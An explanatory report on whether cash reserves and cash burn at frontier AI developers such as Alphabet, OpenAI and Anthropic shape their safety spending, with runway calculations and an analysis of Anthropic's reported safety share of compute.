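# Financial slack, cash reserves and cash burn as conditions for AI safety spending

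## What do financial slack, cash reserves and cash burn mean for safety work?

Financial slack is the money a company has, or can readily raise, beyond what its current operations and commitments need. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, spend part of their money on safety, including research into controlling the models, tests for dangerous abilities, and security against theft and misuse. Most of this work brings in little revenue, and some of it costs revenue, as when a company holds a model back. It is an open question whether developers with more slack do more safety work, and the answer matters because developers get their money in different ways. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are hyperscalers, very large data-centre operators that have profitable core businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs, which have no other large business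 to pay for their AI work and have relied heavily on investors.

### The buffer claim and its rival

Many people expect competition to damage safety most at companies that are short of money. A lab with one year of cash left has to impress customers or investors within that year. If a rival releases a model without finishing its safety tests, the lab can either cut its own tests short or risk running out of money while it completes them. The rival's managers can foresee this and may cut their tests first. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standards because its rivals might do so. A company with large cash reserves can lose some sales and stay in business, so its reserves should protect its safety work from this pressure.

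The argument draws partly on *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay that is not about corporate finance. It describes "multipolar traps", where competitors each sacrifice some value to get ahead until everyone has lost it, and lists excess resources among the things that hold such traps off. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, use "Slack" to mean the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, and say it makes doing the right thing possible, among other things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a corporate version of the claim on 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading. He said the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", in remarks carried by Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Amodei is an interested party, and his statement of intent does not commit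 the company to any particular sum.

The rival claim is that rich companies also face pressure, but of a different kind. Their shareholders have paid for profits they expect to see, and a manager who spends on safety or postpones a product reduces those profits. Even a company in no danger of running out of cash can therefore face margin pressure, the pressure to cut costs or raise revenue in order to protect profit. Investors applied some of this pressure in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% in extended trading after it reported that its cash outflows had exceeded its inflows by $9.07 billion over a quarter, according to CNA's *Alphabet's heavy cloud spending drives bigger-than-expected cash burn* (2026); analysts had expected $36 million. Meta's shares also dropped, after earnings that looked strong at first glance, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative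 free cash flow club*. In both cases, investors were worried about spending on computing capacity, not safety. The episodes therefore show that shareholders mind when cash leaves a rich company, but it would take separate evidence to show that this pressure shrinks safety budgets.

Both claims could be true, since one concerns survival and the other profit. But they have different implications for a company with plenty of cash and shrinking margins, whose safety work should hold up under the buffer claim but suffer under the rival claim.

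### Cash, burn and runway

Cash reserves are the cash and short-term investments that a company holds at a given date. Operating cash flow is the cash it receives from customers minus the cash it pays to run the business, on wages, electricity or rented computing. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Three further quantities follow from these:

- Free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure
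- Cash burn = the amount by which free cash flow falls below zero over a period
- Runway = cash reserves ÷ rate of cash burn

Suppose a lab collects $12 billion a year from customers, pays $15 billion to run the business and buys $7 billion of chips. Its operating cash flow is −$3 billion and its free cash flow is −$10 billion, so it burns $10 billion a year. At that rate, $30 billion in reserves would last three years without new funding, which gives the lab a three-year runway.

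Very different businesses can burn cash at the same rate. A hyperscaler may have a large positive operating cash flow and spend more than all of it on data centres. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported a London research firm's projection roughly along these lines. In principle, such a company can stop burning cash by building less. A lab whose customers do not cover its running costs cannot stop so easily. Comparing the two can also mislead, because a lab that rents its computing pays for it out of operating cash flow, while a company that builds its own data centres counts the cost as capital expenditure.

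Runway calculations also assume a constant burn, but AI developers' contracts often make that assumption false. Because suppliers need years to build computing capacity, developers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of it payable regardless of usage. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*, Amodei answered that the payments are spread over several years and that the company tries to commit to less capacity than it will need and buy the rest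 on the spot market.

Suppose the hypothetical lab has signed a contract that adds $10 billion a year to its costs from the second year, and its revenue does not rise. It burns $10 billion in the first year and $20 billion in the second, which uses up its reserves. Its runway is two years, although dividing its reserves by its current burn gives three. Reserves are therefore not the same as slack. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026 only two non-bank companies held more cash than Anthropic, yet Anthropic needed annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it had promised to spend.

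### Why a loss need not drain the bank account

Profit and loss follow accounting rules, which often record a cost in a different period from the payment, or record one when no payment occurs. In an extreme case, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), $72.4 billion of this was a charge on financial instruments that convert into shares, and the operating loss, the loss from running the business, was only $693 million.

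The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. When the company's estimated value rises, those shares and therefore the note are worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss, though it pays out no cash. On conversion, the company issues shares and the debt disappears. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* put the company's cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion. Accounting losses have also far exceeded the cash used since Anthropic's founding. The company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used about $9.4 billion, against accumulated accounting losses of $132.9 billion.

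A company can also burn cash while reporting a profit. If it buys $10 billion of chips, it may pay at once but spread the cost in its accounts over, say, five years of use, so that only $2 billion a year counts against profit. This is how Alphabet can burn cash despite its very profitable core business. Cash is a better guide than profit to whether a company can pay its safety staff next year, though reported profit still matters if managers or shareholders act on it.

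### Organizational slack

Management scholars have studied spare resources for some sixty years under the name of organizational slack. Richard Cyert and James March developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who each stay only while the company offers them enough. Slack is what remains of the company's resources after the payments needed to hold the coalition together. Osamu Suzuki calls this the most straightforward and neutral definition. Slack builds up in good years and helps the company get through bad ones. It also lets managers fund projects that have strong support inside the company but would be rejected if money were scarce. Much safety research seems to fit this description.

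L. J. Bourgeois described slack as a "cushion" that lets an organization adapt to internal or external pressure and start changes of strategy, in a definition quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly's *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets*. In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), he criticized other writers for discussing slack without trying to measure it, and proposed a measure that an outsider could build from financial data. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), a meta-analysis of 66 studies, examines three commonly distinguished types of slack: available, recoverable and potential.

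Available slack is money that a company has not yet put to use. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The part of that money that Anthropic will not need for its commitments is the obvious AI example of available slack.

Recoverable slack consists of resources that a company already uses but could pull back. In most industries these are overheads, but in AI they can include chips. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so in principle managers can move capacity from training a new model to testing an old one. The same filing describes demand for computing power as consistently above supply, so every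 hour moved to safety tests takes capacity from other work. People are harder to move than chips or cash. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert note that researchers usually regard surplus staff as difficult to redeploy, and an engineer who sells software to banks would need more than a month to become a safety researcher.

Potential slack is money that a company could raise by borrowing or selling shares. Amodei called debt an instrument "available to us" and hoped for an investment-grade credit rating; Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Potential slack depends on the willingness of lenders and investors, and it can vanish just when a company needs it. A company can also turn it into cash while they are willing. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when its listing and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, according to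 WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Managers have discretion over how they use slack, and according to what economists call agency theory, they may use it for their own comfort or ambitions. The evidence on ordinary business performance is mixed. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* found that companies with more of each type of slack did better financially, although part of that link may arise because successful companies accumulate cash. *Organizational Slack in the Global Information Technology Industry* found that companies in that industry with more slack did worse on growth and profit, as agency theory predicts. Both results concern financial performance and may not carry over to safety spending, because a wasteful company might keep a safety team that an efficient one might cut. Alexander's later essay *Studies On Slack* puts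 the best conditions somewhere between total competition and none. That is a reasonable guess for companies too, although his example, the evolution of eyes, comes from biology.

### Paying for safety and giving up revenue

A company can spend on safety directly, by paying for safety staff, their computing power, testing and security, or indirectly, by giving up revenue when it delays a model or restricts who may use it. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports Amodei saying on listing day that his company would have to direct more of its talent to checking that its systems are safe, which would be direct spending. The Indian Express found in the prospectus that the company had decided to delay training a powerful model over security concerns, which put future revenue at risk.

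Managers can plan direct spending on safety a year ahead and trim it by a tenth. A delay tends to come unexpectedly, after a bad test result, and so does its cost. Company accounts include salaries and computing costs, usually under research and development, but not the sales lost to a delay.

Delaying a model can shorten a lab's runway much more than funding safety work. The hypothetical lab above has $30 billion in reserves and burns $10 billion a year, which gives it a runway of 3 years. If it adds $0.5 billion a year of safety work, its burn rises to $10.5 billion and its runway falls to 30 ÷ 10.5 = 2.86 years, a loss of about 52 days. If it instead keeps its safety budget unchanged and delays a model, forgoing $6 billion in cash, it loses 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 years of runway, or about seven months. That is about four times the loss from the safety programme, and the $6 billion would have paid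 for the programme for twelve years.

The two also differ in how much the reserves matter. In the table, the burn stays at $10 billion a year and only the reserves change.

| Reserves | Runway | Lost to $0.5 billion a year of safety work | Lost to a $6 billion delay | Share of runway lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 year | 17 days | 7 months | 60% |
| $30 billion | 3 years | 52 days | 7 months | 20% |
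| $100 billion | 10 years | 174 days | 7 months | 6% |

The safety programme shortens the runway by just under 5% in every row, because it raises cash burn by the same proportion regardless of reserves. The delay uses up most of the poorest lab's runway but very little of the richest lab's. If large cash reserves are a buffer, they should therefore affect a company's willingness to wait more than they affect the size of its safety team. A lab with many safety researchers may still be unable to afford a delay that their findings call for.

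If the hypothetical lab gave up $6 billion of sales, it might lose less than $6 billion in cash, because it would save part of the cost of serving those customers. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If the lab saved costs at that rate, it would lose $5.1 billion in cash and about six months of runway. Under a take-or-pay contract it might save nothing, because it owes the money for the chips even if it doesn't use them. But some customers will wait for the model and buy it later, so the lab would recover part of the loss.

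A company with positive free cash flow has no runway to shorten. If it forgoes the same $6 billion and its free cash flow stays positive, the loss doesn't threaten its survival, but it lowers profit, and managers have to explain the shortfall to shareholders.

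## How much cash do frontier AI developers have, and how fast are they spending it?

In mid-2026 Anthropic, a standalone lab, held more cash than any hyperscaler except Alphabet. By the autumn, three of the four hyperscalers were spending more cash than their businesses generated. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars. The hyperscalers' cash flows cover the three months to 30 September 2026, and Alphabet's and Meta's reserves are as of that date. Other dates appear beside the figures. An asterisk marks a figure that the company has not published and that comes from press reports, most of which cite unnamed people or leaked documents. A dash marks a missing figure.

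| Company | Reserves | Debt | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending plans and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 265.1 | 28.7 borrowed in the quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 of capital expenditure in 2026 |
| Amazon | below 131.7 (30 June) | 48.1 borrowed in the quarter | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | about 220 of capital expenditure in 2026 |
| Meta | 82.5 | 58.7 long-term (early 2026) | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 of capital expenditure in 2026 |
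| Microsoft | below 131.7 (30 June) | 4.9 repaid in the quarter | 58 | 45.2 | 18.6 | about 170 of capital expenditure in 2026 |
| OpenAI | — (raised 122 in March 2026) | none (31 March)* | — | 0.05 (quarter to 31 March)* | −45 (forecast for 2026)* | 665 of purchase commitments (31 March)* |
| Anthropic | 131.7 (30 June), before raising over 107 in November | 6.2 of notes owed to Amazon (30 June) | 3.9 (half-year to 30 June) | — | — | 450 to 807 for computing, depending on the count |
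| SpaceX, owner of xAI | below 131.7 (30 June) | — | — | — | — | about 40 for an equipment lease* |

The upper limits for Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX are inferred from Understanding AI's finding that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves than Anthropic's $131.7 billion at the end of June.

### The hyperscalers

Between April and June 2026, Google spent $1.15 on chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone*. Google covered part of the difference by borrowing and selling shares. In the following quarter, the ratio rose to $1.22 for every dollar. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) put the operating cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $42.3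 billion and its capital expenditure at $51.4 billion, with capital expenditure more than double that of a year before. Without a $5.2 billion payment connected with a 2018 European Commission fine, Alphabet would have spent $1.08 for every dollar generated. Still, in the same quarter of 2025 it had $24.6 billion left over after capital expenditure.

Amazon spent much more relative to its operating cash flow. In the third quarter, it spent $75.9 billion against an operating cash flow of $42.4 billion, or $1.79 for each dollar, based on figures in Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a hostile market commentary. A single quarter can mislead because large chip deliveries may fall in it. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported an operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and a free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, so it spent $1.25 for each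 dollar. Amazon also kept its forecast of about $220 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Freedom Bunker pointed out that it had spent $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves only about $48 billion for the last quarter. Any drop in spending would be short-lived, since *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" capital expenditure in 2027.

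Meta nearly covered its spending in the third quarter, when it generated $32.79 billion and spent $34.91 billion, or $1.06 for each dollar generated (Meta, 2026). It held $82.45 billion at the end of September, but in August it had agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion, more than a fifth of that amount, to settle litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Meta's long-term debt had more than doubled to $58.7 billion by early 2026. Meta's board has since approved a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital. In late October the company was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

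Microsoft alone paid for its data centres out of its own income. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that it had $18.6 billion left over in the September quarter, some $10 billion more than analysts expected. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* (2026) adds that it repaid $4.85 billion of debt. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts its operating cash flow at $58 billion, so roughly $39.4 billion, or 68% of that, must have gone on buildings and equipment. Microsoft's stated capital expenditure was higher, at $45.2 billion, probably because it counts some leased equipment in full when the lease begins but pays for it later.

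That result makes Microsoft's finances look slightly better than they are. The company had expected to spend $50 billion, and its head of investor relations attributed the shortfall to late deliveries by outside suppliers, so Microsoft will pay some of the bill in a later quarter. Microsoft had also changed its accounting for long-term data-centre leases in July. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reported that the company's forecast of capital expenditure fell below analysts' estimates after the change, although its spending plans stayed the same. Microsoft still pays rent on leases it no longer counts as capital expenditure, so its newer figures are hard to compare with its earlier ones or with its rivals' figures.

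Together, the four companies generated about $175.5 billion in the quarter and spent about $201.6 billion, or $1.15 for each dollar generated, the same as Google's figure in the spring. They plan to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Early in the year, forecasters still expected the companies' income to cover the cost. Dubach cites Bank of America strategists who expected the spending to take 94% of operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks.

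The hyperscalers have not run out of cash, because outside investors are willing to fund them. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, over four times what it burned. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt to cover a burn of $33.5 billion. Even without new funding, Alphabet's reserves would last more than seven years at the third quarter's rate of burn, and Meta's almost ten. If Amazon held $131.7 billion, the most it could have had in June, its reserves would last just under a year at the third quarter's rate, or about three years at the average rate of the past twelve months.

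Analysts do not expect the cash burn to end soon. They expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in the summer that analysts projected negative free cash flow in 2027 for all four hyperscalers and for Oracle, another cloud company. Analysts made those projections before Microsoft's strong September quarter.

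### OpenAI

OpenAI buys almost no equipment of its own. Its capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million, less than a thousandth of what Alphabet spent in the third quarter. At the end of March, it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) cites these figures from The Information, a technology news site whose reporters reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. The same statements listed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centres and chips from companies that borrow and build. OpenAI's cash burn therefore comes almost entirely from running costs, which are harder to cut than construction.

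OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue and losses have both grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, according to *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports* (Dina, 2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while revenue triples to about $105 billion.

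In an earlier projection, from a July presentation seen by the Financial Times, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, according to CNA (2026). It expected computing alone to cost about $856 billion by the end of 2030, slightly more than its projected revenue of $840 billion. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

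OpenAI has not published its current reserves, but these forecasts allow an estimate of its runway. Suppose that investors paid in the whole $122 billion at the end of March, that OpenAI had no other cash, and that the $45 billion of burn is spread evenly over 2026. Three-quarters of that burn, $33.75 billion, then falls after March, so OpenAI would end 2026 with $88.25 billion. Burning $40 billion in 2027 would leave $48.25 billion. If the July total still holds, $193 billion of burn remains for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money would run out about nine months into 2028. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

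| Assumption | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| As above | End of September 2028 |
| The whole $45 billion of 2026 burn falls after March | Late July 2028 |
| Revenue in 2027 is $20 billion below forecast and costs do not change | Early June 2028 |
| OpenAI raises another $20 billion | Late January 2029 |
| Burn stays at $40 billion a year after 2027 | Mid-March 2029 |

The estimates suggest that OpenAI's cash would last about 18 to 27 months from December 2026, and about 22 months in the first case. The opening balance has a fairly small effect. Each $10 billion that OpenAI already held in March adds about two months, and each $10 billion that investors have promised but not yet paid subtracts two.

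OpenAI has a runway of nearly two years, which would be comfortable for an ordinary start-up, but its plan lasts until 2030. On the same assumptions, it needs about $145 billion more from outsiders to get there. Raising that money has become harder. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing and has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round. Borrowing is also expensive, according to Dina, because the major agencies have not given OpenAI a credit rating.

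### Anthropic

Anthropic held $20.28 billion in reserves at the end of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026). Six months later it held $131.7 billion. Its cash flow of $3.9 billion accounts for very little of the increase, so roughly $107 billion must have come from investors and lenders. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the interest earned on the reserves in that half-year at more than $1 billion, or about a quarter of the cash flow if Anthropic received it all in cash.

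Anthropic's business went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even within a year. In 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the operating loss was $693 million, even though Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third.

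Reports of Anthropic's third-quarter results differ widely. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. The Financial Times reported an operating loss of $567 million, counting pay in shares as an expense. The adjusted figure probably excludes that pay, which uses no cash, so it is likely to be the better guide to Anthropic's reserves. OpenAI lost about 24 times the Financial Times figure in the same quarter, on three-fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

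Anthropic's listing and private placement raised more than $107 billion in November. With its June reserves, that makes about $239 billion, not counting fees or what the business earned or spent in the second half of the year. Alphabet held $265.1 billion at the end of September. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, it also had a $15 billion bank credit line and the right to draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, Hindustan Times reported.

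Much of this money comes from companies that also sell to Anthropic and compete with it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and together they have promised up to $35 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, and sales through their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would struggle without these three companies, even though it has enough cash to operate for some time without another funding round.

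### How much has Anthropic promised to spend on computing?

Press counts of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to $807 billion, mainly because reporters counted different things in the prospectus or a draft of it. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers cloud computing agreements in the draft. A Reuters count of $518 billion, carried by Business Standard, also comes from the draft and covers cloud, computing and infrastructure. The New York Times arrived at $807 billion by adding up everything in the published version, including chips and data centres, and taking the highest amount each contract could reach. The Indian Express notes that some of those agreements are conditional, and that the final cost of others depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

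The largest contracts show where the money would go. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Commitment | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through 2033 | 114.5 | Minimum, due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon, through 2036 | 110 | Minimum, due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum, due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
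| Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies, through 2033 and 2034 | up to 86 | Ceiling, from the draft |
| SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Either side can cancel at 90 days' notice after an initial period ending in early 2027 |
| Google-designed chips, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | 125–150 | Anthropic's own estimate |
| Everything else in the $807 billion | about 181–206 | Mixed |

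The first five rows are cloud computing contracts totalling $475.9 billion, almost exactly matching the count of at least $475 billion that Herrera and Kahn took from the published prospectus. The draft gave lower figures for Google ($111 billion) and Microsoft ($31 billion), which would reduce the total to $458.5 billion, close to the Wall Street Journal's count. If this reconstruction is right, the lower counts cover only the cloud contracts, and most of the difference from $807 billion is chips and data centres that suppliers have yet to deliver.

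Even the lower counts include money Anthropic may never have to pay. The SpaceXAI contract accounts for a quarter of the $475.9 billion, and Anthropic can leave it in 2027. The firmest part is the $269.4 billion minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though the contracts contain some exceptions. Anthropic's June reserves and the proceeds of its listing would cover almost nine-tenths of that minimum, but only three-tenths of $807 billion.

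Spread evenly over ten years, $807 billion would be about $81 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $67 billion a year, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. It therefore needs to keep growing to use everything it has reserved, but it can grow much more slowly than it has so far. Early in 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that a lab that bought computing years ahead and misjudged its growth by a single year could go bankrupt. Anthropic has raised most of its money and signed most of its contracts since then. Hindustan Times put the agreements made since the end of 2025 at $417 billion.

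Some of the borrowing behind these contracts does not appear among Anthropic's debts. In one arrangement, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs most of the debt. Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Under these deals, Anthropic owes rent, and the company that borrowed the money owes the lenders. Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun grew from about $50 billion in December to $321 billion in June. These overlap with the commitments above, so adding them to the $807 billion would count some capacity twice.

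### SpaceX and DeepSeek

SpaceX owns rocket and satellite businesses as well as the AI developer xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, the largest offering until Anthropic's. Bloomberg reported in October that SpaceX had signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion. Unlike OpenAI, SpaceX has other businesses that could help pay for its AI work. It also rents computing capacity to customers including Anthropic, a direct competitor, whose payments could reach $120.5 billion. Anthropic can cancel, so SpaceX cannot count on that income beyond early 2027.

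DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund paid for the lab's early models. A lab with a single private backer has no public shareholders to satisfy and no funding round to prepare for. Its budget depends on that backer's profits and willingness to keep funding it. Outsiders cannot measure either, because such a private company does not publish the kind of accounts that Alphabet and Meta must.

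### Which companies still fit the contrast?

OpenAI fits the description of a dependent lab almost perfectly. It burns more cash than its customers pay it, has little construction of its own that it could stop, and needs new investors to carry out its plans. Microsoft best fits the description of a rich company, because its profitable business paid for all its data centres and left money over. Alphabet and Meta are also rich companies. They burn cash, but slowly relative to their reserves, and they could stop within a few quarters by ordering less.

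Amazon's business generated almost five times as much cash in the year to September as Anthropic took in revenue, yet at the third quarter's pace Amazon would run through its reserves sooner than OpenAI. If lenders withdrew, Amazon could halve its building programme and have cash left over, while OpenAI would have to break contracts or shrink the business that brings in its revenue.

Anthropic no longer fits the contrast between hyperscalers and labs. Investors supplied nearly all its cash, as one would expect of a standalone lab, but they have already paid it and cannot ask for it back. The company was not burning cash in the first half of 2026, and even before its listing it had larger reserves than three of the four hyperscalers. Its weakness is the size of its commitments, which would matter if revenue stopped growing. For 2026, comparing safety spending at "hyperscalers" and "labs" would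 therefore group the developer with the second-largest reserves with the one most in need of money. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is more informative, since they sell similar products and rent computing from some of the same suppliers but differ greatly in how long they could go without new funding.

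## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and do the richer ones do more?

No frontier developer is known to publish a safety budget, so outsiders cannot directly compare each company's safety spending with its cash. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of a different quantity to safety, and people who knew its safety team say it fell far short. For the other developers, there are a few old staff counts, and an outside panel has graded their conduct but not their spending.

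### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic released the figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, five days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. The post covers how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out, how closely the company watches its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic included computing power partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company describing it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

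The quantity is a simple ratio:

- Safety share of compute = computing power used for safety research ÷ all computing power used for AI research and development

Anthropic measured the ratio over the week of 13–20 July 2026. Safety research here means work such as alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying what happens inside them) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The ratio excludes computing power used to serve customers.

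Many projects serve both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced both equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. Critics might answer that a company has an incentive to describe a low number as an underestimate. If such dual-purpose work took up 10% of research computing, counting it as safety work would raise the safety share to 16%.

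Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, alongside the 6%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, Mint and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describe it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI itself carries out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* less precisely gives a range of 6% to 12% "depending on the type of research". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says instead that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing, which is not a claim about safety. This is probably a misreading, since EconoTimes published more than five weeks after the others, which appeared within about a day of Anthropic's post and agree with one another.

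If the majority is right, safety took less than 6% of Anthropic's research that was not AI-driven, because the 6% average includes AI-driven research, where safety took 12%. If AI-driven research used a fifth of the computing, it contributed 0.2 × 12% = 2.4 percentage points to that average. The other four-fifths contributed the remaining 3.6 points, so safety's share there was 4.5%. If AI-driven research used two-fifths, safety's share of the rest was only 2%. One possible explanation is that the largest training runs, which use the most computing, are capability work that people still direct.

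A single week in July is weak evidence for these conclusions, and Anthropic has not shown how typical that week was. Infobae notes Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training large frontier models, so the safety share changes with the training schedule even when the safety teams do the same work. For example, a lab that uses 6 units of computing on safety and 94 on capability has a safety share of 6%. If a training run ends and capability work drops to 54 units, the share rises to 10%.

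The 6% also covers only research computing, which is a fraction of what Anthropic does for safety. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for alignment, security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against dangerous use, and policy. The 6% excludes the salaries of the people who do this work. It may also exclude the computing that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. According to Mint, an automated monitor screens every action of some 30,000 agents before the action takes effect, and another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, of which about 50 reach a human. Ghaffary describes the whole safety share as "safety monitoring", while the other reports call it safety work or safety research. If Anthropic left the monitors out, safety could account for well over 6% of the computing it uses internally.

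Revenue that Anthropic gives up is missing too. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned the company's record, Amodei listed costly decisions, including very aggressive filtering of biological questions, the delay of the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had a substantial cost, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. None of these decisions uses much research computing, and any one of them could have cost more than a year of interpretability experiments.

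The share of computing that a company reports spending on safety depends on which work it counts as safety and which total it divides by. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, sort the jobs into capability and other work, publish the totals about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. They would count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing on capability research, 4% on other research and 4% on classifiers that detect misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. This company could truthfully report safety as 4% of all its computing, as 8% if it includes the classifiers, or as 5.9% of its research computing (4 ÷ 68).

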